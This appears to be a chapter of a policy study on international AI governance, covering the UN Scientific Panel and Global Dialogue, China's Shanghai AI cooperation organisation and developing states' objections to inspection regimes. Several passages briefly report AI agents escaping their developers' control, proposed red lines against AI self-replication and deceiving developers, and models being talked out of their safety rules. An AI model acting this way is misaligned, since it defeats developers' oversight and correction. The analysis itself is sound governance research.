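| Final resolution, 26 August | As in the third revision | Consultations to agree on "common understandings" |

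The Panel has less freedom to investigate than earlier proposals would have given it. Under the February paper, it would have scanned for new developments, warned of them early and started research on what countries lacked. Under the March draft, it would also have assessed AI's capabilities. In response, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) asked for a clear statement that the Panel would not do new research. The resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits the Panel to "synthesizing and analysing existing research". It mentions neither capabilities nor early warnings, although the UN still calls the Panel an early-warning system.

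The boldest institution proposed in any draft was the "Plenary on AI". CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* described it as a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year. It would have discussed the Panel's work and helped choose the committee that appointed the Panel's members. This would have given governments a permanent forum for AI, and perhaps a place to negotiate stronger rules later. The Plenary stayed in the draft for less than three weeks, and CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* records that both it and the appointment committee were removed.

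Governments had more trouble deciding what the Dialogue should lead to. The second revision, published as the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), replaced the declaration with a chapter in a later review. The third restored a stronger outcome, a resolution. On 17 July the two ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), proposed a negotiated declaration under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless someone objects. They gave governments until one o'clock the next afternoon to object. Someone presumably did, because a fifth revision followed, and the final text has no declaration.

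Neither a declaration nor "common understandings" would bind anyone, but later negotiators can build on a declaration, as the drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty built on General Assembly resolutions. Common understandings could take the same form if governments are willing, or could be just a few paragraphs that nobody disputes.

No draft from February to July proposed inspecting companies, monitoring their models or enforcing rules. The resolution also fell short of the advisory body's modest plan for a twice-yearly dialogue that would cover serious incidents. It provides for one meeting a year of up to two days and does not mention incidents.

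The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August 2025 without a vote. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus, while the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, said it had shown "considerable flexibility", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States let the text pass, although it could have demanded a recorded vote. It did so at the same meeting on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against.

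### How the Panel works

The Secretary-General chooses the Panel's 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, must disclose conflicts of interest, and cannot work for the UN. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The first open call, in autumn 2025, drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026) reported that the UN's digital office, its telecommunication agency and UNESCO reviewed the candidates before Secretary-General Guterres recommended his list. He picked 19 women and 21 men from all the UN's regions, including two from the United States.

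At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, who later briefed the Security Council, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The Panel must publish one summary report a year and present it at the Global Dialogue. It may also write shorter briefs on subjects it chooses, and its co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

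UN officials support the Panel's work but do not review or approve its findings. Governments do not approve them either, so the Panel is freer than the IPCC, where governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. The IPCC's procedure is slow and lets governments soften the wording, but they find it hard to disown the result afterwards. A government that dislikes the AI Panel's report can say that it never agreed to it.

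Doubts about the Panel's independence remain. Britain asked the members to publish their rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. After the Panel's first report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the report still did not show how the Panel secures its independence. Funding could also become a problem, because the resolution gives the Panel no budget of its own. It relies on the UN's "existing resources" and voluntary contributions, including from companies. Donations must be public, but an AI company could still help pay for the study of its own products.

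Two limits in the Panel's mandate matter more for a comparison with the IAEA. Its members have no right to see anything a company keeps private, and they can consider only non-military AI. Because of the second limit, even with inspectors the Panel could not check whether AI was being diverted to weapons, as the IAEA does for nuclear material.

### The vote on the members

Governments created the Panel by consensus but appointed its members by recorded vote on 12 February 2026. The United States called for the vote, objecting that the Panel and the Dialogue overstepped the UN's mandate. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 members did not vote.

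Ukraine abstained, though its delegate supported the Panel. The delegate had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, citing the expert's reported role in managing a leading state-owned bank. China's delegate wanted the Panel to make capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI themselves) a "core issue".

The 117 votes show wide support for an international assessment of AI, but they aren't evidence of support for inspections, because the Panel cannot inspect. The American vote is more informative, because an agency would need far more from the United States than the Panel does.

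### The preliminary report

The Panel's first findings appeared in July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. They covered seven areas, including the technology's direction, the economy, human rights, children and governance. According to UN Geneva's *AI Governance*, the report raised the possibility of "catastrophic harm", caused either by AI alone or by malicious people using it.

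Two figures in the Panel's report affect what an agency would have to do. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the report found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. An inspectorate for the largest machines would therefore do most of its work in two countries. The Panel also found that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, they would grow between three and eight times in the year between reports.

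The Panel's members warned that policymakers need scientific evidence, but that by the time it is clear, it may be too late to act. One remedy is to give a body the power to inspect companies before the evidence becomes public. The Panel did not propose this, and its co-chairs declined to make any policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise its work.

The Panel can describe a growing danger but has chosen not to say what should be done about it. That restraint probably protects the Panel, which already has one powerful opponent. But it leaves a gap in the advisory body's plan, which relied on scientific assessments to alert states if they needed to reconsider an agency. The Panel's next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in May 2027. Before then, it plans briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work. None is specifically about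 agents escaping their developers' control, as happened at OpenAI in the month the Panel reported.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher counts of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

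The agenda had four subjects: AI's opportunities and wider effects, the gap between countries with and without AI, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. Six months of consultations beforehand had drawn more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues noted that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is awkward for supporters of an agency, because only governments can create one.

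The meeting produced no joint declaration. In the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a reporter asked whether anything concrete would come out of it. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador and one of the meeting's two co-chairs, pointed to a summary that the co-chairs would write. She also mentioned an "AI Partnership Hub", where governments and others can voluntarily list projects they are working on.

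The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the summary's four areas of emerging agreement. The first is that AI holds promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks. The second is that large divides in computing power, skills and data persist. The third is that AI's developers and users must respect human rights and protect children. The fourth is that nobody can govern AI alone, so countries should cooperate through compatible approaches, for which the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform", meaning a place to meet. None of the four includes a rule for frontier AI that an inspector could check.

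None of the 27 government delegations that spoke on the second afternoon asked for an agency with inspection powers, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Bahrain came closest to proposing something binding. With the Digital Cooperation Organization, a group of mostly developing countries, it was leading "exploratory work" towards a study for a global AI treaty. Mali wanted an international framework with clear rules, mainly to protect developing countries' rights and their control over data.

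Others set limits on what the UN should do. The Dutch minister said making national systems compatible "does not mean one rulebook for the world". Indonesia's minister summed up her country's principle as "capacity before compliance". Britain saw three jobs for the UN: building shared evidence, maintaining common principles and helping countries benefit from AI. The American representative said voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security that could adapt fast enough.

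Several speakers wanted common testing, a step short of inspection. Chile proposed a network of countries that would test AI under common rules. Germany announced a national institute that would evaluate advanced systems and work with partners abroad. These plans would leave testing to national bodies, but an international inspectorate would need the same skills and methods.

The silence about inspections is only limited evidence that ministers did not consider an inspectorate urgent. The session's official theme was how to spread AI's benefits, each minister had only a few minutes, and governments that care most about safety may have raised it elsewhere. The silence is still some evidence, because a minister could have called for an inspectorate in one sentence.

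### A step towards an agency, or a substitute for one

The Panel and the Dialogue perform the two weakest of the five functions, assessing the science and hosting talks. The UN says the Panel will not set rules or enforce standards and the Dialogue is "not a regulatory or enforcement body". The Dialogue could start setting standards if its common understandings included tests or risk thresholds for states to adopt, but governments are not obliged to include them.

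Mishra and Manger's *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2025) called the resolution a "substantive step towards global AI governance". People who hope for an agency can point to climate change, where governments set up the IPCC in 1988, it reported in 1990, and they signed a treaty in 1992. As a next step on AI, the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must consult governments on common understandings, with the Panel's work as background. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed using the meetings to produce a global roadmap. Some experts at a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the Panel's report had already widened the UN's focus from capacity-building to safety and security.

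The climate precedent supports only part of this hope. The scientific panel's assessments led to negotiations and reporting, and helped to bring about a treaty within a few years. But more than three decades later, no international inspectorate can enter a country's power stations to check its emissions.

The Panel and the Dialogue arguably serve as a substitute for an agency. The resolution directs the Dialogue towards sustainable development and closing digital divides, with safe AI as one of seven topics. Neither body is tasked with working out how inspections might work, so an agency would be little closer to opening in 2027 than it was in 2024. Yet governments can point to the two bodies when asked what the UN is doing about dangerous AI. Guterres stopped asking for an agency in the period when members agreed on the Panel and the Dialogue.

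Civil society groups had begun to worry before governments finished negotiating. In June 2025 Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported "serious concerns" about whether the two bodies would deliver effective governance. After Geneva, an expert in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues reported said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions without creating new frameworks. If that is right, the UN will go little further than the Panel and the Dialogue.

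The record up to December 2026 favours the second view, that the Panel is a substitute for an agency. Governments had many chances to add something an inspector could use, such as incident reports, access to unreleased models or a commitment to negotiate rules, and they took none. The Panel can be a substitute without governments having intended it, and there is no evidence that they created it to prevent an agency.

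The best chance to change course comes in 2027. Guterres's request in November 2026 for a risk framework with independent oversight gives the second Dialogue a much more demanding subject than the first had. If governments agree in New York on even one measurable requirement for frontier models, they will have to discuss who checks it. They could also decide not to continue, because the resolution schedules only two Dialogues, in 2026 and 2027, and leaves the future of the panel and the Dialogue to the Compact's review, in the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

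## China's proposals for a global AI body

In October 2023 China backed talks on an international institution to govern AI under the UN, a more ambitious idea than the Panel and the Dialogue, which it also supported. Less than three years later it founded its own international AI organisation, outside the UN and without inspectors.

### What Beijing asked for between 2023 and 2025

At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, warned that AI could become like a runaway horse. He called for AI systems to be evaluated throughout their life cycle and said people must be able to pause them at critical moments. He also said the UN should coordinate the writing of guiding principles. He accused certain developed countries of building exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' technology in pursuit of hegemony, a complaint China has repeated in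 almost every later statement.

A pause button would be a restriction, the most powerful of the five functions, if an international body controlled it. Zhang did not say who would control it, and a company or a national regulator could also do so.

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, and it remains the basic statement of China's position. Its last clause supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". The Chinese text also separates discussing (讨论) from establishing (成立), so China committed only to the talks. The institution would coordinate major questions of AI development, security and governance, but China listed no powers for it, and it could coordinate without any beyond hosting talks.

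Other clauses of the initiative come closer to what an inspector would need. China called for a risk-based system of testing and assessment, and for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, but it did not give these tasks to the proposed institution. It also called for respect for national sovereignty and opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology, by which it plainly meant American export controls.

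In 2024 China sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build and use AI. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July. The resolution covers only civilian AI and is about training, infrastructure and access. It was a diplomatic success for China, but it contains nothing that an international body could check.

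A year later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China issued a thirteen-point plan with more on safety, which Xinhua published in translation as the *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It calls for timely risk assessments, a widely accepted safety framework, a system for testing AI and the sharing of information about threats. It also backs the UN's Panel and Dialogue. The plan's request for common standards is fairly detailed, but it leaves testing to countries and companies.

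### The organisation in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same conference on 26 July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). For almost a year, no other country formally announced that it would join (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the new body as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Caixin Global (2026) describes it as "operating outside the UN system".

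The 2023 initiative described a somewhat different institution, which was to come out of talks under the UN. China may have decided that those talks would never produce one. An organisation of willing states also doesn't need the consent of the United States, which by then had voted against even appointing the members of a scientific panel.

Eight more states signed within weeks. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, lists 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026): 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya, Vietnam and Iran. No European Union member is on the list, nor are India, Japan, Britain or the United States. The members have roughly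 40% of the world's population, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that. SESEC cites a higher Chinese estimate of nearly half the world's population.

By November there were 38. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2026), China's legislature, approved the agreement on 6 November. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was the first country to ratify it and hoped that more would join. He added that China would keep working to bring the organisation into operation, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the global South (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua).

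The agreement enters into force only after three ratifications, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean who has reviewed its articles. No second ratification appears to have become public by early December. The organisation has a treaty, a seat and 38 signatories, but it probably does not yet exist in law, so calling the signatories "members" may be misleading.

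The organisation's Council, made up of all the members, takes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council needs a quorum of two-thirds of the members and tries to reach consensus. If it fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum and as few as 18 could carry a decision. Unlike in the UN Security Council, no state has a veto under these rules, including China. But Magliveras points out that the organisation could begin work with only three members, two of which would be a quorum, making it hardly more than a bilateral arrangement.

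The organisation's money will come from annual contributions, on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, and from paid projects. Companies, individuals and other governments may also donate if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese AI developer could help fund the body that coordinates AI rules, though this matters less for a body that runs training than it would for one that carries out inspections.

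### How it differs from an inspectorate

The agreement covers only civilian AI. Magliveras lists six functions for the organisation: matching members' needs with suppliers; building capacity; coordinating strategies, rules and technical standards; carrying out joint science and open-source work; promoting global governance that converges with the UN's; and cooperating with other organisations. One of the organisation's purposes is to address AI's risks collectively, but none of the six functions gives it a way to find out what a developer is doing.

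| Function | What the Shanghai organisation can do |
|---|---|
| Assessing the science | Support joint research; the agreement creates no scientific panel |
| Hosting talks | Hold an annual Council meeting and set up working groups |
| Setting common standards and tests | Coordinate members' rules and technical standards |
| Inspecting | Nothing |
| Restricting or penalising | Nothing |

The body China proposes would mostly promote AI. A member could receive training, software and perhaps computing power without declaring what it did with them, unlike a country that receives the IAEA's help.

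The organisation might become stronger. Magliveras thinks it could produce binding principles without a new treaty, and that the UN would then find its work hard to ignore. That is possible, but the agreement's wording on rules and standards, "align and coordinate", is a weak basis for binding anyone. China is the only member whose companies train models near the frontier, and the United States, which has most of the computing power, is not a member. Even if the members gave the organisation inspectors, those inspectors would spend nearly all their time in China and have no access to most of the machines that matter.

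The absence of inspections is understandable, because they would have subjected China to scrutiny that its main rival, the United States, escaped. Their absence is therefore little evidence of whether China would accept inspectors under an agreement that also bound the United States.

### China at the Security Council in 2026

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, set out its position twice in the autumn. On 23 September, at the session where Altman and Amodei spoke, he began with trade, saying that every country had the right to choose its own AI products and services. He said forcing countries to take sides would split technical standards and make systems incompatible, which he called a serious hidden danger to global security. Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) also reports that he called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation against AI's "endogenous and derivative"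 risks. These terms (内生 and 衍生) distinguish dangers that arise within the technology from those that arise from its use. An AI system that escapes its developer's control would fall under the first. On military AI, he asked states to be prudent, avoid an arms race and leave the final decision to humans.

Cross-border emergency response is a practical idea, and it was timely after the July attack on Hugging Face. But governments could set it up as a network of contacts, like the one national computer-security teams already use to warn one another.

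On 24 November Fu returned to the Council for a debate on technology and conflict. He asked states to support the UN as the main channel for governing technology and to work towards widely agreed frameworks and standards. He called safety and controllability a bottom line and said AI must always stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026). Xinhua's English report, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*, leaves out the passage on human control but keeps the one on technological barriers. Someone who read only the English report would think China is less concerned about safety than it says.

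At the same meeting, Guterres asked for a framework for frontier AI with independent oversight. In Xinhua's two accounts, Fu supports a framework but does not mention oversight. Short news reports can leave out a lot, as the English one does, but independent oversight was the most demanding part of Guterres's request, and Chinese support for it would have been news.

Fu's reference to "the legitimate rights of all countries to use technology for peaceful purposes" echoes the right to peaceful nuclear technology in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China has made this argument for years, and in 2021 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on peaceful uses of technology that included a complaint about undue export restrictions. But China has so far not mentioned the inspections that countries accept in return for access to nuclear technology.

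### Chinese experts on verification and the nuclear comparison

Some of China's most senior scientists go well beyond their government's proposals. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, have issued joint statements since 2023. Their Chinese signatories include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University; Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu; and Xue Lan, who has chaired the government's expert committee on AI governance.

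In Beijing in March 2024, the participants recalled how scientists and governments had worked together during the Cold War to avert nuclear catastrophe. They proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving its own developers. They also wanted governments to require registration of models and training runs above certain thresholds.

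Their Venice statement that September comes closest to proposing an inspectorate. It called for independent audits of developers' safety claims and for research into ways of verifying what developers, and potentially other states, say about their AI. It envisaged an international body that would ensure countries adopted a minimum set of measures, including registration and "tripwires" (test results that would trigger a response). Such a body would set standards and check on national regulators, but might never need to send anyone into a data centre. This role resembles the certification of jurisdictions that Trager and colleagues have proposed.

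In July 2025 the group met again in Shanghai and called for internationally verifiable red lines. Li Qiang announced his organisation in the same city just after the meeting. Its founding agreement, a year later, contained no red lines and no means of verification. The scientists evidently have access to officials, but either they had not persuaded them on this point or the officials did not think this was the right organisation for it.

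Few Chinese experts appear to have argued for copying the IAEA itself. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction, but he suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI. He and Zhang Linghan later sat on the UN advisory body, which had doubts about the nuclear analogy that they may not have shared. Xue describes AI governance as a "regime complex", in which many overlapping institutions each deal with part of the problem. That view is hard to reconcile with a single powerful agency, but it is compatible with verification, which Xue supported by signing the Beijing statement.

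Other Chinese commentary is mainly about who gets the technology. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, an English summary of a Chinese institute's analysis, describes two diverging paths, a multilateral, open-source one centred on the new organisation and an American one centred on export controls. It says China regards those controls as an attempt to preserve technological hegemony. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, said that governance was badly fragmented and that developing countries had far too little say. Tsinghua University's CISS, in *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), likewise presented the organisation as a stronger voice for the global South.

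These views suggest that people who already see chip controls as containment could see a nuclear-style regime such as Belfield's chip agreement as the same policy in treaty form, though they are not arguments against inspectors as such. China denounced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory for years before joining in 1992 as one of the five states with a recognised right to nuclear weapons.

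But Belfield's scheme would also let China earn access to the best American chips, which it cannot currently buy however well it behaves. A Chinese strategist might reasonably prefer that to the current arrangement. Much would depend on who ran the agency and whether American laboratories had to admit the same inspectors.

### Binding rules, or influence and access?

One reading of China's record is that Beijing sincerely wants binding global rules for AI. It has said since 2023 that AI must stay under human control, it has named the UN as the right place for rules, and it signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which accepted that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Concerns about sovereignty have also not stopped China from accepting inspections in another field. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and international inspectors have visited its chemical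 plants ever since.

The Chinese government requires companies to carry out a security assessment and register their generative AI before they offer it to the public, so China could enforce an international rule if it agreed to one. It is less well prepared to take part in joint testing. In 2025 it created an association as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, mainly to represent China in talks. In its early months, the association did not appear equipped to test frontier models itself.

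The other reading is that China wants influence, and access to technology for itself and its partners. Three outside experts give versions of this view in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 expects the organisation to normalise China's state-centred approach to AI governance, so that members then promote it in more important forums. Veronika Blablová doubts that the organisation's main purpose is to write norms. She calls it an "institutionalized container" for projects that China already runs with individual countries, and thinks it would give China a standing group of supporters at the UN and open markets to Chinese AI. The economist Alicia García Herrero discusses Xi's wider strategy, which she thinks is to make open Chinese models the world's default, even though models that anyone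 can download earn their makers little.

China has funded measures that fit this second reading, since they all promote AI, though the sums look small. Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is a thousand a year, or fewer than eight for each of the more than 130 countries in the Group of 77. CEIAS also lists cooperation centres and a weather-warning system that uses AI. Guterres said in Shanghai that China has also nominated a centre for the UN's own training network.

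China's organisation would give its other members access to technology, but it cannot supply China with what American export controls withhold, because no other member makes the most advanced AI chips or the machines that manufacture them. China would instead gain customers, users of its models and votes against the controls.

China took part in the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign the agreement by 27 countries and the European Union to work on identifying thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks. That September, it also declined to endorse a non-binding "blueprint for action" on military AI at another conference in Seoul. Neither text provided for inspections. If China were eager for binding rules, it would probably have supported the work on thresholds, unless it objected to the meetings being held outside the UN.

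On balance, the record supports the second reading. Everything China has founded or funded spreads technology or coordinates policy, and nothing it has proposed would let outsiders inspect a Chinese laboratory. The evidence on inspections is limited, however, because no government has offered China a draft inspection agreement to accept or refuse. The two motives can also coexist. A state that feared losing control of AI might still want its companies to sell as much of it as possible, as the American laboratories do.

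Blablová raises the possibility that the organisation could push for more rigorous testing of Chinese models as they spread. Studies have found that users can talk some leading Chinese models out of their safety rules more easily than comparable Western ones. China would not have to reopen the treaty, because the Council can already create subsidiary bodies, and one of them could test models that members are about to adopt. Nearly all of those models would be Chinese if the organisation succeeds in its other aims. Such a body would be far weaker than the IAEA, but it would be the first international body to examine a Chinese frontier model with China's consent.

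## Developing states' objections to a non-proliferation model

Most of the countries that signed China's Shanghai agreement are developing states, which have a long-standing grievance about the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Critics say that the treaty, by recognising only five nuclear-weapon states, wrote the inequality of 1967 into law. They fear that limits on who may build advanced AI would entrench current inequality in the same way.

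### The argument and its nuclear precedent

Applied to AI, the objection runs roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI will be a major source of wealth and power, so countries that cannot build it will depend on those that can.
2. Very few countries can build it now.
3. Any limit on who may build it needs a dividing line, and the countries already building it would end up on the right side.
4. The others would receive promises in return that they could not enforce.
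5. Treaties like this last for decades, so the line would outlive the reasons for drawing it.
6. The regime would therefore turn a temporary lead into a permanent privilege.

Nobody seriously disputes that few countries can build frontier AI. Miami Herald's *UN's Guterres warns AI outpacing oversight, urges global rules to protect children* (2026) reported UN Scientific Panel figures showing that countries other than the United States and China have only a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. The richer of these countries hold much of that tenth. Ownership is just as concentrated. In a joint statement published in July by CIPESA (2026), an African digital policy group, two civil society coalitions said that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90% of AI data centre capacity. A data centre in a developing country may therefore give that country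 little more control over AI.

The nuclear record gives critics good reason to distrust promises about peaceful technology and disarmament. The IAEA helps non-nuclear states with power, medicine and farming, but the countries that export sensitive technology decide who may buy it. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets its own rules outside the agency. In 2008 the group allowed India to buy civilian reactors and fuel, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India could keep its nuclear weapons and still receive the same trade as states that had kept their treaty promises for decades.

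The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty has given up its weapons. In 2017, 122 states, most of them developing countries, voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The NPT's history also supports the worry about permanence. The treaty's original term was 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. By agreeing to this, the non-nuclear states gave up their best chance to make renewal depend on disarmament.

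India stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty largely because it considered the treaty discriminatory. Jaswant Singh, who soon became India's foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid" in Foreign Affairs in 1998, the year of India's second round of nuclear tests. Brazil made similar complaints for three decades before it joined the treaty in 1998.

Nuclear inspectors spend most of their time in states without the bomb, but an AI inspectorate that monitored the largest training runs would spend most of its time in the United States and China. It would find almost nothing to inspect in Bolivia. The objection's weakest premise is therefore that the leading countries would escape the rules. A limit on the pace of frontier AI could even narrow the gap between those countries and the rest, because countries behind the frontier could keep advancing until they reached it.

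The objection is much stronger against an agency with the power to grant or refuse permission for training runs. If India planned its first frontier training run after such an agency opened, it would need approval from a board that would surely include the United States and China, both of which would have trained their own models without needing permission. The IAEA's example reinforces this concern. Its outgoing Board designates 13 of the 35 members of the next Board, mainly because they are the most advanced in nuclear technology.

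Non-proliferation rules could also hurt countries with no plans to train a frontier model. Many of them rely on open-weight models, which local developers can adapt. An authority that required developers to keep control of their most capable models would cut off that supply, leaving the poorest users with the fewest alternatives.

### What governments have said about AI

Governments have mostly complained about exclusion in general and have said little about an agency. In a statement that Uruguay delivered in New York on 8 May, the Group of 77 (2026) said that a few countries and corporations, mainly from the North, control the data, infrastructure and computing power behind AI. It said developing countries "must not remain mere consumers" of the technology. It criticised restrictions on the flow of technology and called any approach that excludes most of the world's population unacceptable.

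These complaints would apply to an AI regime that rationed chips or licensed only a few countries, but not to every inspectorate. The statement mentions neither an AI agency nor the NPT. The Group also said that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks", which supporters of inspections could endorse. However, the harms it had in mind were bias, lack of transparency, surveillance and manipulation, and it did not mention loss of control.

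Two months later in Geneva, the Group of 77 called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It praised the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, said "we have established the institutions", and called implementation the next challenge. This suggests the Group had little interest in another institution, though it did not rule one out.

The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, took a similar position in a July 2025 statement on AI governance. They supported each country's right to shape its own AI policy and technology, and wanted all countries to have fair access, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *BRICS leaders seek governance framework for inclusive access to AI*. A body that could forbid a training run would conflict with that right, but one that only inspected and reported might not if its members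 had consented.

The members of these blocs differ more than their joint statements suggest. India accepts that frontier AI is dangerous. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, as did Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, according to Computer Weekly. All of these countries except Brazil also signed the ministerial statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records their agreement that frontier AI could pose severe risks by helping non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons. A government can therefore object to a two-tier regime and still take the danger seriously.

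India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the Paris summit in February 2025 that governing AI also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the global South. That November he proposed a global compact on AI to the G20, with human oversight, safety built in from the design stage, and bans on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. Such a compact would set standards that governments could apply without foreign inspectors.

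Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the UN General Assembly in 2024 that AI needed intergovernmental governance in which every state had a seat. In September 2026 he returned to the Assembly and called for the regulation of Big Tech and AI, warning against technologies without rules, transparency or ethical boundaries, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Lula does not object to regulation as such. But Brazil and ten African states were among the founding signatories of China's global AI co-operation organisation, which has no inspection powers (the signatories are listed in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026).

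The African Union's 2024 AI strategy treats the technology mainly as a means of development. African leaders and companies who met in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. Both plans concern building AI in Africa, so they are better evidence of Africa's priorities than of its attitude to inspections elsewhere. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, went further than the Union in September 2026, when he signed a call to explore an international institution that could help verify compliance.

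Groups outside government use harsher language. The two coalitions in CIPESA's statement said the current course of AI had consolidated "neocolonial structures of development". This could be an argument against an agency that protected the leading companies or, equally, for one that inspected them. The South Centre, a research organisation that developing countries' governments set up, is somewhere between the activists and the diplomats. It said in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that a handful of large economies could not decide the governance of AI alone.

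### What they ask for instead

The South Centre made seven requests that cover most of what developing countries want. It asked for control over how others use national data to train AI, money for infrastructure, training partnerships, compulsory technology transfer, support for open-source models, rules that are compatible without being uniform, and a real part in setting safety standards. Compulsory transfer, the most ambitious request, would require companies to hand over knowledge that they now sell or keep secret. The Group of 77 asked only for transfer "on fair and equitable terms".

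The proposed funding is small. In his February speech in New Delhi, *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, Guterres (2026) set a target of $3 billion for his proposed Global Fund on AI. Shared equally among the 134 countries in the developing states' bloc, that would be about $22 million each. Guterres said in Geneva that private investment in AI infrastructure approached half a trillion dollars in 2025, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. The fund would equal about 0.6% of that investment and would depend on voluntary contributions.

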